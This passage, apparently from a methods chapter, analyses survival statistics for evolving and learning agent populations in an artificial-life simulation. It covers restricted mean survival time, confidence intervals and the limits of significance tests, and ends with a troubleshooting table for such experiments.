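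*Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* recommends dividing each group's observed number of extinctions by its expected number to get a rough measure of how much the groups differ. The result is 1.26 for the neural populations and 0.81 for the rule-based ones, so at any given time a surviving neural population was about one and a half times as likely to die out as a surviving rule-based one.

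That ratio is useful only if the relative risk stays fairly constant. Exploration might kill many young learners but help the survivors later, and the survival curves could then cross. Bland and Altman point out that the log-rank test is unlikely to detect a difference when the curves cross, so the experimenter should always plot them.

### Restricted mean survival time

Restricted mean survival time is the average time survived up to a fixed limit, which equals the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve. For group A, the area up to step 2,000 is

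$$400\times1+300\times0.83+500\times0.67+800\times0.44\approx1{,}339$$

when the calculation uses unrounded values for the curve. The average for group B is 783, so group A lasted 556 steps longer.

When no run is censored before the limit, as in Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's experiment, the experimenter can calculate the restricted mean by counting each unfinished run as 2,000 steps and taking the average. That is why their columns for the mean and the restricted mean contain the same numbers. The true averages would be higher. If every population alive at the limit had lasted another 1,000 steps, the average would have been 1,195 steps with learning and evolution and 1,101 with learning alone, and the gap would have grown from 61 steps to 94.

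Restricted means have the advantage of being in steps, which makes it easy to judge whether a difference is large enough to matter. The standard error of a difference between independent groups is

$$SE=\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2}$$

For adding evolution to learning in neural agents, the calculation is

$$1{,}075.45-1{,}014.62=60.83,\qquad SE=\sqrt{7.72^2+7.15^2}=10.5$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 40 to 81 steps. For evolution alone compared with random walking, it is

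$$836.85-863.79=-26.94,\qquad SE=\sqrt{4.81^2+5.24^2}=7.1$$

so evolution alone shortened survival by about 13 to 41 steps.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo write that neural populations with learning alone had lower survival than most other groups at every step, but this conflicts with their tables. In the tables, these populations did much better than those with fixed weights, both in average survival and in the number still alive at the end. The tables are more trustworthy because the separate measures agree.

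### What the differences mean

Evolution added about 6% to the survival of neural populations that learned, and evolution alone did about 3% worse than random walking. Both differences are clearly larger than chance would explain, but small. The standard deviation between trials is about eight times the gain from evolution, so luck mattered far more than evolution in any single world.

White, Rassweiler and colleagues argue in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results* that such tests mainly measure how many times someone ran the program. They cite a model of lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed in which the formula chosen for the lobsters' hunting had a highly significant effect across nearly 24,000 runs. The researchers who built the model looked at the results and concluded that the formula made little difference. White and colleagues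 advise deciding beforehand how large a difference would matter.

They also object that the programmer already knows the groups differ, because the program treats them differently. This objection is weaker here, since nobody could have told from the code whether evolution would lengthen or shorten survival. Standard errors help establish the direction of a difference, as long as readers then look at its size. The eight groups allow 28 pairwise comparisons. If there were no real differences, about one or two comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level, so the experimenter should name the main comparisons in advance.

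#### Were there too few generations?

Evolution alone may have had too little time to work. Populations that only evolved lasted 837 steps on average, and an agent that starts with full energy, keeps moving and never eats takes about 333 steps to starve. But well-fed agents could reproduce much sooner than that, because one plant restores an agent's full 100 units of energy and an agent needs only 60 to breed. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo do not report the number of generations.

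Populations with fixed random weights lasted 69 steps longer than those that evolved without learning, with a standard error of about 7. Too few generations would explain why evolution failed to help, but not why it shortened survival, so something about inheriting weights must have hastened extinction.

Mutations may have damaged working networks. If newborns in the fixed group received new random weights, those populations may also have stayed more varied, whereas relatives in an evolving population share the same bad habits. Selection could also have favoured agents that ate and bred quickly until they ran out of food. To separate these causes, an experimenter could add one group in which newborns copy their parents without mutation and another in which the program chooses parents at random. Records of births and plants in each world would also help.

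#### Would another world give the same result?

All 32,000 trials used the same rules for food, carnivores and breeding, including the same probability of plant growth and the same rate at which new carnivores appeared. The random seeds changed the starting layout and later chance events but not these settings, so the narrow confidence intervals apply only to worlds that share them.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo could have divided the same number of trials among ten kinds of world, with 400 trials per group in each. If survival times varied about as much as in the original world, the standard error for the gain from evolution would be about 33 steps in each world. That is too large to measure a gain of 61 steps precisely, but small enough to detect a gain or loss of 200 steps.

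A survival experiment should include some larger worlds. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* reports that useful behaviour in small simulated worlds sometimes appeared and then vanished because of early accidents or the spread of harmful mutations. Larger worlds were more stable, so a result from a 100-by-100 grid might not hold on a much bigger one.

The 202-step advantage of rules over neural networks needs the same caution, and its cause is also unclear. Rules replaced both of the agent's networks, so the advantage could come from better moves, better inherited goals or both. Testing agents that use rules for one part and a network for the other would show which change mattered.

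### Finding the cause of a problem

Different problems can look the same on a plot of survival time. The table lists common symptoms, each with its likely causes and a run that would help tell them apart.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Run that would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Average lifespan stays flat for many generations | Predators and prey are improving together, or neither is improving | Time early and late prey against the same early predators. Late prey last longer if they have improved. |
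| Prey live longer but have no more surviving offspring | Prey have learned to hide, or predators have become worse | Put late prey with early predators. If the prey lose their advantage, the predators have become worse. |
| A trait spreads in some runs but not in others | Genetic drift, or several stable outcomes | Repeat the runs in a larger world with neutral marker genes. Differences due to drift should shrink. |
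| Learners live long but rarely breed | The reward discourages mating, or agents cannot find mates | Remove any penalty for mating from the reward. If births stay low, place agents closer together. |
| Trained agents do well but newborns do not improve | Learning hides inherited differences, or the task keeps changing | Keep the task constant. If newborns still do not improve, hiding is more likely. |
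| A population collapses after a long period of success | The inherited reward has decayed, or the population was unlucky | Restart many copies from before the collapse, half of them with an early generation's reward. |
| Evolution does worse than fixed random weights | Mutations do damage, or selection favours behaviour that harms the population | Turn off mutation in one group and choose parents at random in another. |
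| Bodies stop changing early | One family has taken over, or the program scores new bodies too soon | Give discarded bodies much longer training. If they overtake the survivors, the program scored them too soon. |
| Most populations reach the time limit | The limit is too short, or the world is too easy | Continue a random sample for several times as long. If they still survive, reduce the food supply. |
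| A small difference is highly significant | A modest effect everywhere, or a larger one that depends on the world | Repeat the comparison with different food supplies, predator numbers and world sizes. |
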